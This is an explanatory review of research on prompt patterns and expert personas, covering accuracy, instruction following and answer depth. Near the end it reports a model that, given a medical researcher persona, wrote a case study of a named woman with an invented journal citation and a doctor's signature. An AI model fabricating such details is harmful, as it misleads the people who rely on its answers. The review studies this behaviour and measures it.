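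Sclar and colleagues also marked most of their answers by probability, so some of the large gaps they found may have come from the marking. Tests of the template pattern are especially prone to this problem. If a template makes the model put its answer where the marking program looks for it, measured accuracy will rise even though the model knows no more than before.

Still, Hua and colleagues go too far when they conclude that wording has minimal impact on whether answers are correct. They had people mark the answers to a sample of questions under all 12 wordings, and the verdict varied for 27% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. Average accuracy barely changes because some answers go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong. The stable average is reassuring for someone comparing models, but much less so for a user with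 one question.

A program can mark instruction following without an answer key. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023, uses requirements such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Nobody has to interpret the result, but the program checks only whether the text meets the stated requirement, so 400 words of nonsense would pass a 400-word minimum. In the charity's schedule of weeks, tasks and people, a program could confirm that every line has the right form but not that the tasks are in a sensible order.

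LLM judges can assess meaning, and they are cheap to run. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from a Google judge and an OpenAI judge, and the LLM marking closely matched human marking on a sample of the answers. However, their judges were given the correct answers. When there is no answer key, as with a plan or a piece of advice, the judge has to apply its own criteria, and it may give higher ratings to answers that are long, confident or similar to its own. A persona changes the style of an answer, so it could raise the rating without improving the advice.

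Human raters can also be swayed by style, and they are slow and expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small. Raters shouldn't know which prompt produced which answer, but this is hard to arrange with personas because an answer that begins "As a security reviewer" reveals which prompt was used.

### Testing variants of real templates

In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) surveyed the prompts developers write and ran a small experiment with human raters. They extracted 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications on GitHub, including tools from Uber and Microsoft, and used a language model to label each template's components.

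| Component | What it contains | Share of templates |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The main instruction or question | 86.7% |
| Context | Background and input | 56.2% |
| Output format or style | The form the answer should take | 39.7% |
| Constraints | Restrictions on the answer | 35.7% |
| Profile or role | Who the model is acting as | 28.4% |
| Workflow | Steps the model should follow | 27.5% |
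| Examples | Samples of a good answer | 19.9% |

A manual check of 5% of the prompts put the precision of the component labels at 86%, so the shares are approximate. The shares also reflect only what developers do, and a developer may include a role because it helps or because the tutorial they copied had one.

Mao and colleagues tested three versions of templates that ask for JSON on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. The first version asked only for JSON, the second also named the fields, and the third both named and described them. Five templates with three inputs each gave 15 prompts per version. Two people rated how well the output followed the format on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama's average rose from 3.09 to 4.66 when the prompt named the fields, and to 4.90 when it also described them. GPT-4o's averages were 3.21, 4.86 and 4.96. Ratings of the content also rose between the first and third versions,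 from 3.70 to 4.47 for Llama and from 3.50 to 4.53 for GPT-4o.

The first jump in the format rating is partly due to how format was measured. Raters checked whether the field names and the number of fields were consistent, and a model is unlikely to use consistent names if the prompt doesn't provide them. The improvement in content is more informative because raters judged whether the output matched the intent of the prompt.

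In another experiment, Mao and colleagues tried to remove the extra text that White and colleagues had found hard to get rid of. They added one sentence to the 15 fullest prompts, telling the model to provide nothing beyond the JSON. The share of clean outputs rose from 40% to 100% for Llama and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. The effect on Llama is too large to be luck. But 15 successes out of 15 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20%, far too high for most software. About a sixth of Llama's outputs also had markers around the JSON that the raters accepted but a strict program might reject.

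The last experiment found that when a template contained a long document, both models followed the developer's instructions better if the instructions came after the document. Llama's average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.63 and GPT-4o's from 4.26 to 4.60. None of the experiments tested whether removing the role from a template changed anything, so they provide a good deal of evidence about formats but none about personas.

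### Mining developers' conversations

Researchers can look for prompt patterns in existing conversations instead of running an experiment. A popular source is DevGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers shared. DiCuffa, Zambrana and colleagues (2025) used it in *Exploring Prompt Patterns in AI-Assisted Code Generation* to find out which of seven patterns gets developers a satisfactory answer in the fewest prompts.

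DiCuffa and colleagues took conversations linked to issues (bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A script searched for keywords, with "You are" or "act as" indicating a persona, "step-by-step", "recipe" or "guide" a recipe, and "template" or "formatting" a template. They kept only closed issues and pull requests, assuming that the developer had by then reached a satisfactory outcome.

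One group of researchers ranked the patterns by giving each answer an "effectiveness score" and dividing each pattern's average score by its average number of prompts. A higher ratio was supposed to mean a more efficient pattern.

| Pattern | Pull requests: prompts | Pull requests: ratio | Issues: prompts | Issues: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 7.1 | 14.5 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Context and Instruction | 8.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 13.6 |
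| Output Automater | 8.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| Question | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Simple Instruction | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| Persona | 10.7 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 52.9 |
| Template | 146.7 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 12.3 |

DiCuffa and colleagues name Context and Instruction, which combines background information with a request, as the most efficient pattern in both sets, but it came second in both by their own figures. The recipe was first for pull requests and last for issues, while the persona was first for issues and second to last for pull requests. If these numbers measured a property of the patterns, they shouldn't change so much between two kinds of page on the same website. The template's average of 147 prompts probably reflects a few very long conversations.

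The effectiveness score mostly measures how long ChatGPT's answer is, not how well the prompt works. It gives half a point for every word, plus small amounts for a high ratio of answer to prompt and for positive sentiment. A 200-word answer gets 100 points for its length, while the most positive sentiment possible adds 0.2. DiCuffa and colleagues found that the scores differed between patterns by far more than chance would explain, but this mostly means that some keywords go with longer answers.

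The keywords are unreliable too. "You are" also appears in "if you are using Windows", and "code", which counted as a sign of the Output Automater, can appear in almost any programming conversation. As an example of a recipe, DiCuffa and colleagues quote a developer who describes, step by step, how a function should read a file. The quoted text contains none of the recipe keywords, and it isn't a recipe in White et al.'s sense, because the developer already knows all the steps and doesn't ask for missing ones.

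Even with perfect labels, the comparison wouldn't show which patterns work, because developers choose their prompts to suit the task. Someone who needs a single command asks one short question, while someone redesigning a program may write a careful prompt with a role and a template, then come back thirty times because the work is going well. The difficulty of the task affects both the number of prompts and the choice of pattern. A closed issue also doesn't prove that ChatGPT's answer was good, since the developer may have solved the problem another way or given up on it.

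Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba (2025), in *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?*, used the same collection but labelled it more carefully. A language model classified about 12,000 prompts. Two of the researchers then labelled a tenth of them without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched in 97% of cases. About 83% of the prompts contained no persona, examples or request for step-by-step reasoning, and about 5% contained a persona.

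They ran the resulting 7,624 code files through SonarQube, a program that checks for signs of poor maintainability, unreliability and security holes, and found no significant difference between the patterns on any of the three. This is better evidence than DiCuffa et al.'s ranking, but it doesn't prove that patterns make no difference. Most files had no problems, which left little room for improvement, SonarQube doesn't check whether the code did what the developer wanted, and the developers still picked their own prompts.

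A controlled study avoids the labelling problem by handing out the prompts. *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025) uses prepared templates for several patterns, in which a fixed passage explains the pattern and the user adds the question. But the paper uses "Cognitive Verifier" as another name for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in steps. In White et al.'s version, the model asks the user further questions, so a result for one might not hold for the other.

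### When the catalogue is its own evidence

The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* is among the papers that treat this question as settled. It states that "research supports the effectiveness of prompt pattern catalogs" and cites four works, but it doesn't describe a comparison with and without a pattern for any of them. One is the catalogue, which contains no measurements. Another is the companion paper on code quality by five of the catalogue's authors, which the survey credits with "significant improvements" without giving a figure. The other two are about prompting in companies and how people use several prompts to resolve an issue.

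Della Porta and colleagues are more sceptical. They write that the catalogue "has yet to be validated by the scientific research community", which is partly why they chose other patterns for their own analysis. They also describe an earlier attempt to evaluate the catalogue's patterns, in which Wu and colleagues had two language models score ChatGPT's responses in DevGPT. Output Customization, the category that includes the persona, template and recipe patterns, came out as the most effective. This is at least a measurement, but it has the weaknesses of both mined conversations and judges without an answer key.

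People can build on a well-known catalogue without testing its patterns. Senath, Athukorala and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Ingredient Substitution in Food Recipes*, cite White and colleagues for patterns that produce "more accurate results", a claim that doesn't appear in the catalogue's persona entry. Their prompt addresses the model as a master chef whose "culinary prowess knows no bounds" and adds the template and Context Manager patterns. They report no results for a prompt without the persona, though they did test how much information about the dish to include. Giving the dish's title as well as the missing ingredient raised the share of correct substitutes from 7.5% to 9.5% with one model and from 9.0% to 10.7% with another.

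## Does telling a model to be an expert make its answers more accurate?

Telling a model that it is an expert usually makes little difference to how many questions it gets right. Two well-known papers reported large benefits in 2023, but most of the larger tests since then have found small gains or small losses. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared the persona with and how they marked the answers.

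### Why people expected a gain

A model's training text comes from people who know their subject and people who don't, so a prompt that tells the model it is a mathematician might lead to better mathematics. On this view, the model already has the knowledge, and the persona only affects whose writing it imitates. White and colleagues claimed less than this for their persona pattern, but the advice spread quickly. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that told people to give ChatGPT a role.

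The argument leaves out post-training, which developers have already used to push the default assistant towards correct answers. If they succeeded, an expert persona can add little more. People who claim expertise online also don't always have it.

### The early positive results

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested GPT-3.5 on 12 sets of reasoning questions. They first sent the model a message giving it a role, for example that it was an excellent math teacher and the user was one of its students. They collected several replies and picked the one most in character, then put the message and that reply before every question. GPT-3.5 scored higher with the role than without it on ten of the 12 sets, and roughly the same on the other two, where it already scored above 97%.

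The biggest gains came on three tasks where GPT-3.5 didn't write out its reasoning when given the plain question. On one of these, which involves joining the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the plain question also helped on all three tasks, and helped more than the role did on two. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role works partly by prompting the model to reason in steps, as a teacher would when explaining a problem. Some of their roles came close to asking for this outright, such as the recorder who would "fully record the whole process" in a task about people swapping objects.

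On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning anyway, and the math teacher still raised accuracy by ten points. But so did several less likely candidates, at least in part:

| Role | Accuracy on AQuA |
|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| No persona | 53.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
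| Math rookie | 45.3% |

AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so GPT-3.5 answered only one more correctly as a mathematician than as a farmer. Most of its improvement therefore didn't come from mathematical expertise. The wording mattered about as much as the role. Telling the model in one sentence that it was a math teacher gave 57.1%, and the score rose to 63.8% as Kong and colleagues made the prompt more elaborate. The last 2.4 points came from adding an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics to the model's prepared reply. Kong and colleagues didn't put the same effort into improving the plain question.

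In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each request. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it described a physicist who specialises in atomic structure, then answered as that physicist. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with answers written without an expert description. It rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the plain answer better 23% of the time.

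This result shows which answers GPT-4 preferred, and it judged them without an answer key. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, which may have influenced its judgment. A fixed sentence telling GPT-3.5 to imagine being an expert in the field left the length almost unchanged. The custom descriptions often contained part of the answer. For example, the physicist's description mentions protons, neutrons, electrons, the nucleus and the electron shells, and a plain question that listed those topics might also have produced a fuller answer.

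*ExpertPrompting* became a standard reference for the idea that expert personas improve answers. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tried to reproduce the benefit on reasoning questions with known answers and found an average gain of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This tested the claim that most people took from *ExpertPrompting*, but it wasn't a strict replication because *ExpertPrompting* hadn't measured accuracy.

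### 162 roles and no gain

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens reversed their finding between two versions of the same paper. In the 2023 version, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, they tested three models, including a small version of Llama 2, and reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over the question alone. For the 2024 version, they tested nine models from four families on 2,410 factual questions from MMLU and found that adding a persona gave no overall improvement and sometimes did harm. They changed the title to say that "a helpful assistant" is not really helpful. The models, questions and prompts all differed between the two versions, so it's hard to say which change explains the different results.

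The 162 roles included 112 occupations, along with family members, friends, colleagues and various kinds of AI. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, did better than roles from other fields, but by an average of only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the better roles were more common words, closer in meaning to the question, or more predictable to the model. The correlations were weak, and some changed direction from one model to another.

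Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy would rise considerably if someone could pick the best role for each question. But the best role was identified by checking which one gave the right answer. If 162 people guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would almost certainly be right without any expertise. A useful test requires choosing the role before seeing the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including a classifier that identified a question's subject 78% of the time. Most of the methods were barely better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, they were worse.

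A persona changes individual answers, but mostly in unpredictable ways that cancel out on average. Hua and colleagues saw much the same effect when they only paraphrased questions.

### Three tests for a persona

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, including White et al.'s catalogue. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some didn't compare their results with those from a prompt without a persona. The papers also rarely separated the parts of a persona that should matter from those that shouldn't. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore proposed three tests of how a model should respond.

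Write M(p, T) for the model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) for its accuracy with no persona. The first test, Expertise Advantage, is the difference between an expert in the task's subject and no persona:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Telling a model to be an expert should either improve its accuracy or leave it unchanged. It need not produce a gain, because a good model should be competent without being told to act like an expert.

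The second test, Robustness, uses personas with details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour. It takes the worst result among them:

Rob(T) = min Adv(p, T), over all irrelevant personas p

This should be zero. The third test, Fidelity, covers details that ought to matter, such as level of education. The researcher ranks the personas by how well they should do, ranks them again by how well they did, and compares the two rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is

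τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match, and it should be positive.

Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of algebra questions right with no persona and 72% when told it is an expert in algebra. Its Expertise Advantage is 2 points. It scores 71%, 69% and 64% when told its name is Kai, Fatima and Gustavo, respectively. Its Robustness is −6 points, the drop with the name Gustavo, although the average change is −2. It scores 60%, 66%, 71% and 69% with personas that have a primary school, high school, college and graduate education. Five of the six pairs of education levels are in the expected order and one is reversed, so its Fidelity is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

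High Fidelity is useful for simulating a pupil's mistakes, but for someone who only wants correct answers, it mostly means that a badly chosen persona can reduce accuracy.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested expert personas on nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some personas, such as "an expert in biology", stayed the same for the whole task. For others, a model read each question and named three areas of expertise: one broad, one focused and one niche. One example in its instructions listed human health, sleep disorders and somnambulism for a question about waking a sleepwalker.

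Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks with a focused expert persona and getting significantly worse on none. But Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks with a niche one, twice as many as it improved on. Accuracy tended to rise or stay the same on history tasks, and to stay the same or fall on physics and engineering tasks.

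Across all the models, the focused and niche experts produced a significant average gain, but the fixed experts, which are closest to what a user would normally write, did not. The narrower personas may have helped because they contained hints. "An expert in computing the area of a circle" tells the model what to calculate. For a task that requires trusting a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, a sample persona was an expert in using such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction about how to answer. Giving the same hint without a persona, as in "This question is about the area of a circle", would show how much the persona itself adds.

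Irrelevant details did more harm. In the worst case, a name or favourite colour lowered the score by almost 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, these details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks. Some of these effects are probably due to chance, because the metric uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours. If names had no effect and each had a 2.5% chance of producing a false drop, and the comparisons were independent, the worst of twelve would look significantly worse on about a quarter of the tasks, which is too few to explain the 59%.

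Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant persona details. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried two remedies: telling the models to ignore irrelevant details, and having them answer without a persona before revising the answer in character. Both made models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust, but smaller ones generally got worse. If "Your favorite color is green" can change accuracy, a difference between one expert prompt and no persona may not be due to expertise. A better experiment would include an irrelevant persona as a second control.

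### Better manners, worse recall?

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that the effect of an expert persona depends on the kind of task. They wrote 12 personas at three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert personas and 66.3% with the longest.

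The same kind of persona raised scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that an LLM judge rates from 1 to 10. The largest gains were in extracting information from text (0.65 points) and in science and engineering (0.60), with smaller gains in reasoning, writing and roleplay. Scores fell by 0.65 points in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. Most of these changes are uncertain, because each category has only ten questions and the margins of error for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, were about 0.2 to 1.0 points.

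Some of the improvements are easy to see. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a short, vague message when asked to draft an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. With a professional writer persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points for feedback, and the judge's score rose from 7 to 9.

Hu and colleagues also tried a "safety monitor" persona, which tells the model to look for possible harm and resist dangerous requests. They tested it on 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals. The shortest version, "You are a safety monitor", produced half that increase. They measured refusals only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

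The paper's example of damaged accuracy is a question about the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. There are 36 equally likely outcomes, and only a pair of ones gives less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. Without a persona, Mistral-7B gave this reasoning and scored 9 out of 10. With the mathematician persona, it claimed that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" give a total less than 3, and scored 1.5. The full version of that persona includes an instruction to double-check every arithmetic operation. Mistral's score also fell across the whole mathematics category, from 9.05 to 6.10, so the bad answer is unlikely to be just an accident.

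Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when the model learned each skill. It picked up facts and basic reasoning in pretraining, and format, tone and refusal in instruction tuning. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens the skills learned in instruction tuning. They suggest it may also put the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

The explanation is plausible, but it fits the results partly because the researchers sorted the categories after seeing the results. For instance, they list basic reasoning among the skills from pretraining, but when the Reasoning scores rose, they grouped that category with the skills from instruction tuning, arguing that it benefits from structured formatting. Scores also rose on science questions, even though those depend on facts.

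The results for individual models are less consistent. This table compares each model's results with no persona and with an expert persona matched to each category. The two R1 models were trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MT-Bench average | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
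| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Telling models to be an expert lowered MMLU accuracy for every model. The gains on MT-Bench were not consistent across models, and Mistral got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay.

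Llama's drop on MMLU looks more like a measurement problem than forgetting. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Hu and colleagues used the same "helpful assistant" persona for MMLU's miscellaneous subjects, where Llama scored 68.0%. They scored MMLU by the probability of each answer letter, a method Hua and colleagues had found very sensitive to wording.

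Several experiments could test this explanation. The simplest is to have the models write out their answers instead of choosing a letter, then mark those answers against the key. If accuracy no longer drops, the persona had disturbed the choice of letter and not the knowledge behind it. Another is to replace the persona with neutral text of the same length, since any extra text might lower accuracy. A third is to compare versions of a model from before and after instruction tuning. If Hu and colleagues are right, a persona should lower accuracy much less in the earlier version, which hasn't yet acquired an instruction-following mode.

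### Using a persona only where it helps

Hu and colleagues also built a system called PRISM that applies what a model learns from personas to some requests and not others. It has five steps:

1. For each of the 12 personas, the model writes questions that should suit it.
2. The model answers each question with and without the persona.
3. The model compares the two answers twice, in both orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
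4. A small classifier, the gate, learns to recognise the questions on which the persona won.
5. A set of extra weights, called an adapter, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

When a user asks something, the gate decides whether to switch the adapter on. If it stays off, the original model answers.

Hu and colleagues had to redo the third step. At first, they had each model score the two answers separately, and Mistral-7B scored the mathematician's answer higher in 68 of 100 comparisons, although a stronger judge had found that this persona cut Mistral's mathematics score by almost three points. Mistral was giving higher scores to long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right, which is also a reason for caution about GPT-4's preference for the expert answers in *ExpertPrompting*.

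PRISM kept Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy at 71.7%, raised its MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76 and raised refusals from 60.3% to 63.7%. It improved the combined score of all three instruction-tuned models tested. On Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety prompts, so PRISM protects accuracy mostly by leaving the persona out. A user can do the same without training a model, by using a persona for an email and dropping it for a factual question.

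### Why the studies disagree

The task explains some of the difference. Kong and colleagues saw their largest gains where a role got GPT-3.5 to write out reasoning it would otherwise have skipped. In Hu et al.'s MMLU test, the models couldn't write anything before choosing a letter, so a persona couldn't help in this way.

The result depends just as much on the baseline prompt. Qwen's standard system prompt already describes it as a helpful assistant, so in Hu et al.'s experiment the expert prompt replaced one persona with another. Simply removing Llama's standard system prompt lowered its MMLU score by 4.4 points, more than the shortest expert personas did in their main comparison.

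In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and report gains of up to 44 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, a set of five-option questions, where adding a role raised accuracy from 23% to 67%. The score without the role was probably so low because the marking program, which searched each response for a letter from A to E, often picked out the wrong one. Guessing would give a similar score, but it is a less likely explanation because the model solved over 85% of a set of grade-school math problems without answer options when given the same kind of plain prompt. Marking errors would also explain why a smaller Gemma model scored 3.9% when told to be a poet, far worse than guessing.

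Khan and colleagues also report only the best role and position for each model and benchmark. For most of the open models, they tried two roles in three positions and compared the best of these six prompts with the better of two plain ones. If the eight prompts differed only by chance, a role prompt would score highest 75% of the time. Across all models and benchmarks, role prompts scored highest about two thirds of the time.

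Luz de Araujo and colleagues used single-sentence personas, which may explain why they found less harm than Hu and colleagues. In Hu et al.'s experiments, long personas lowered MMLU scores more than short ones did, but led to more refusals of harmful requests. Longer personas usually also contain more instructions, so length may not be the cause. Hu and colleagues also found that Llama did better with the persona in the system prompt than in the user message, while placement hardly mattered for two other models. Khan and colleagues tried placing the persona before, after and on both sides of the question, and found that no position was consistently best.

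Finally, the effect of a persona depends on the model's training. Hu and colleagues found that personas lowered MMLU scores more, and increased refusals more, in models with more training in following system prompts. The R1 models improved at reasoning, coding and science with almost any persona, expert or not, perhaps because any long introduction led them to reason at length.

### What this means for current models

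Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion. The models most people use in late 2026 are much stronger, so the exact losses probably don't carry over. Stronger models are less likely to get the answer format wrong, and many now reason before answering without being asked, which should also remove the main advantage that Kong and colleagues found for roles.

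Tests on stronger models support this. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas such as "a world-class physics expert" didn't reliably improve models' accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that experts from the wrong field sometimes reduced it. *Basil et al 2025*, a set of online notes on the report, lists six models from OpenAI and Google, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". The more recent law school test had a similar result, though it left frontier models little room to improve.

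A simple expert label therefore seems unlikely to make current models much more accurate. A small gain is harder to rule out, especially if the persona names a narrow field that fits the question. In Luz de Araujo et al.'s tests, larger models benefited more from personas written for each question.

Low-knowledge personas are a clearer risk. Basil and colleagues found that telling a model to be a layperson or a young child often reduced accuracy, and according to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the toddler persona did so consistently. Someone who wants a simple explanation is better off asking for one a child could follow than telling the model to be a child.

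## What else changes when a model is given a persona?

People mostly give a chatbot a role when they want a report, a plan or advice, tasks that have no single correct answer. For these tasks, a persona often produces longer and more specialised answers, but it makes models much worse at following other instructions in the same prompt. Hu and colleagues saw part of this pattern in small models, which wrote better emails and refused more requests when given a persona but scored lower on exams.

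### One request, with and without the role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. In each request, the user had given the model a role, and the researchers wrote a second version without it. In one pair, both versions are requests for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries, and the only difference is the phrase "as a data scientist".

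Both versions also contained the same one to three IFEval-style requirements, such as a number of sentences, a banned word or a fixed closing phrase. An answer passed only if it met every requirement. For qualities that a program can't check, a language model wrote a list of yes/no questions about each task without seeing the role, and an LLM judge applied the same list to both answers. The share of questions an answer passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5.

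Three of these scores matter most here, and the last three columns of the table show how each changed with the persona. Expert depth measures whether the answer sets priorities and deals with trade-offs and unusual cases. Procedure measures whether the answer is complete and usable, not just an outline. Grounding, which Ji and colleagues call non-fabrication, measures whether the answer avoids specific facts, such as statistics or citations, that nothing in the conversation supports.

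| Model | Answers meeting every requirement | Expert depth | Procedure | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
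| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Every model did worse on the requirements, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the requirements, so the judge's taste did not affect the results, and the drop barely changed when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length. The drop was largest for requirements on the body of the text, such as word counts and banned words, and smaller for outer features like titles and section labels.

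One of their examples shows how this can happen. A user asked for a regular expression, a kind of search formula, to find mentions of a 13th month's salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the formula. As an analyst, it also introduced and explained the formula, and said that the formula contained no commas, as instructed. That was true, but the response still broke the instruction because the explanation contained four commas.

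Many people set a word limit in their prompts, though few ban commas. Basmov and colleagues found that prompts in software usually contain several instructions, so for a developer, the drawbacks of adding a role could outweigh the extra depth.

The drop is surprisingly large for such a small change to the prompt. Ji and colleagues compared each role only with a prompt with no role, so any added framing might have the same effect.

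### How solid are the gains in depth?

Ji and colleagues convert the scores to percentages by dividing by five, which gives gains in depth of up to 20 points. But the scale runs from 1 to 5, so the largest gain, 0.99, is about a quarter of the range.

Gains this large appeared only in the four Qwen models, the largest of which was also the judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about half as much or less. Llama's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth, and its scores for procedure and factual correctness both fell by about a quarter of a point.

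To check for favouritism, Ji and colleagues had four model judges rescore 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model. All four scored procedure higher with the persona, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. The Qwen, Gemini and GPT judges also scored depth higher, by 0.28 to 0.37 points, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored it only 0.05 higher. The original judge's depth gain on these pairs was 0.35, far below the 0.96 it gave the same model on the full set, so the 200 pairs may not be typical.

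Length also explains part of the gain. Among pairs of Qwen answers of similar length, the average gain fell from 0.97 to 0.46 for depth and from 0.69 to 0.23 for procedure. The persona made the answers longer, so the extra depth is still a real effect, but the drop suggests that a user could get some of it by asking for a more detailed answer.

Three people also applied the checklists to 100 pairs without knowing which answer was written with the persona. They agreed with the judge about as often as with one another, and their scores for depth and procedure closely tracked the judge's. So the judge applied the checklists sensibly, though checklist scores don't show whether an expert would find the advice sound.

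### Unsupported details

The evidence that a persona weakens grounding is less clear. Average grounding scores hardly changed, and GPT-5.4's improved. For the Qwen models, the small average loss disappeared after adjusting for length. But when the judge compared the two answers directly, it preferred the persona's answer on grounding only 22% to 36% of the time. This comparison covered six models and excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

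The two results are compatible. Most answers scored close to 5 on grounding, so the averages had little room to differ. A head-to-head comparison can detect a slight difference, but it shows only which answer has more unsupported detail, not how much more.

Ji and colleagues also sorted 321 grounding failures by type. These made up 7.3% of the largest Qwen model's responses with a persona. About a third involved statistics, and a quarter involved named people, products or institutions. The researchers checked only whether the conversation supported these details, not whether they were true.

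The most extreme example is a request for a detailed medical case study of a named woman. Without a persona, the model refused. With a medical researcher persona, it wrote the study, and later in the conversation it added a journal article with authors, volume and page numbers, and the signature of a doctor at a named medical centre. Its scores for depth and procedure rose from 1 to 5, while grounding fell from 5 to 2.6. A refusal gets full marks for grounding because it contains no facts, so part of the trade-off arises because the model answered at all.

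Later turns are less strictly controlled than the first. A language model played the user and responded to the chatbot's previous message, so the two conversations could soon diverge. Grounding in the Qwen models fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second turns and hadn't recovered by the fifth. But the judge considered the whole conversation up to each turn, so one invented statistic could lower the scores for several turns.

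### Expert answers can be harder to read

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different drawback in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*. They wrote 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with a neutral prompt, a short expert label such as "You are an expert economist", and two versions of a fuller role description. A closest-match search chose the role for one version, and a second model chose it from a shortlist for the other.

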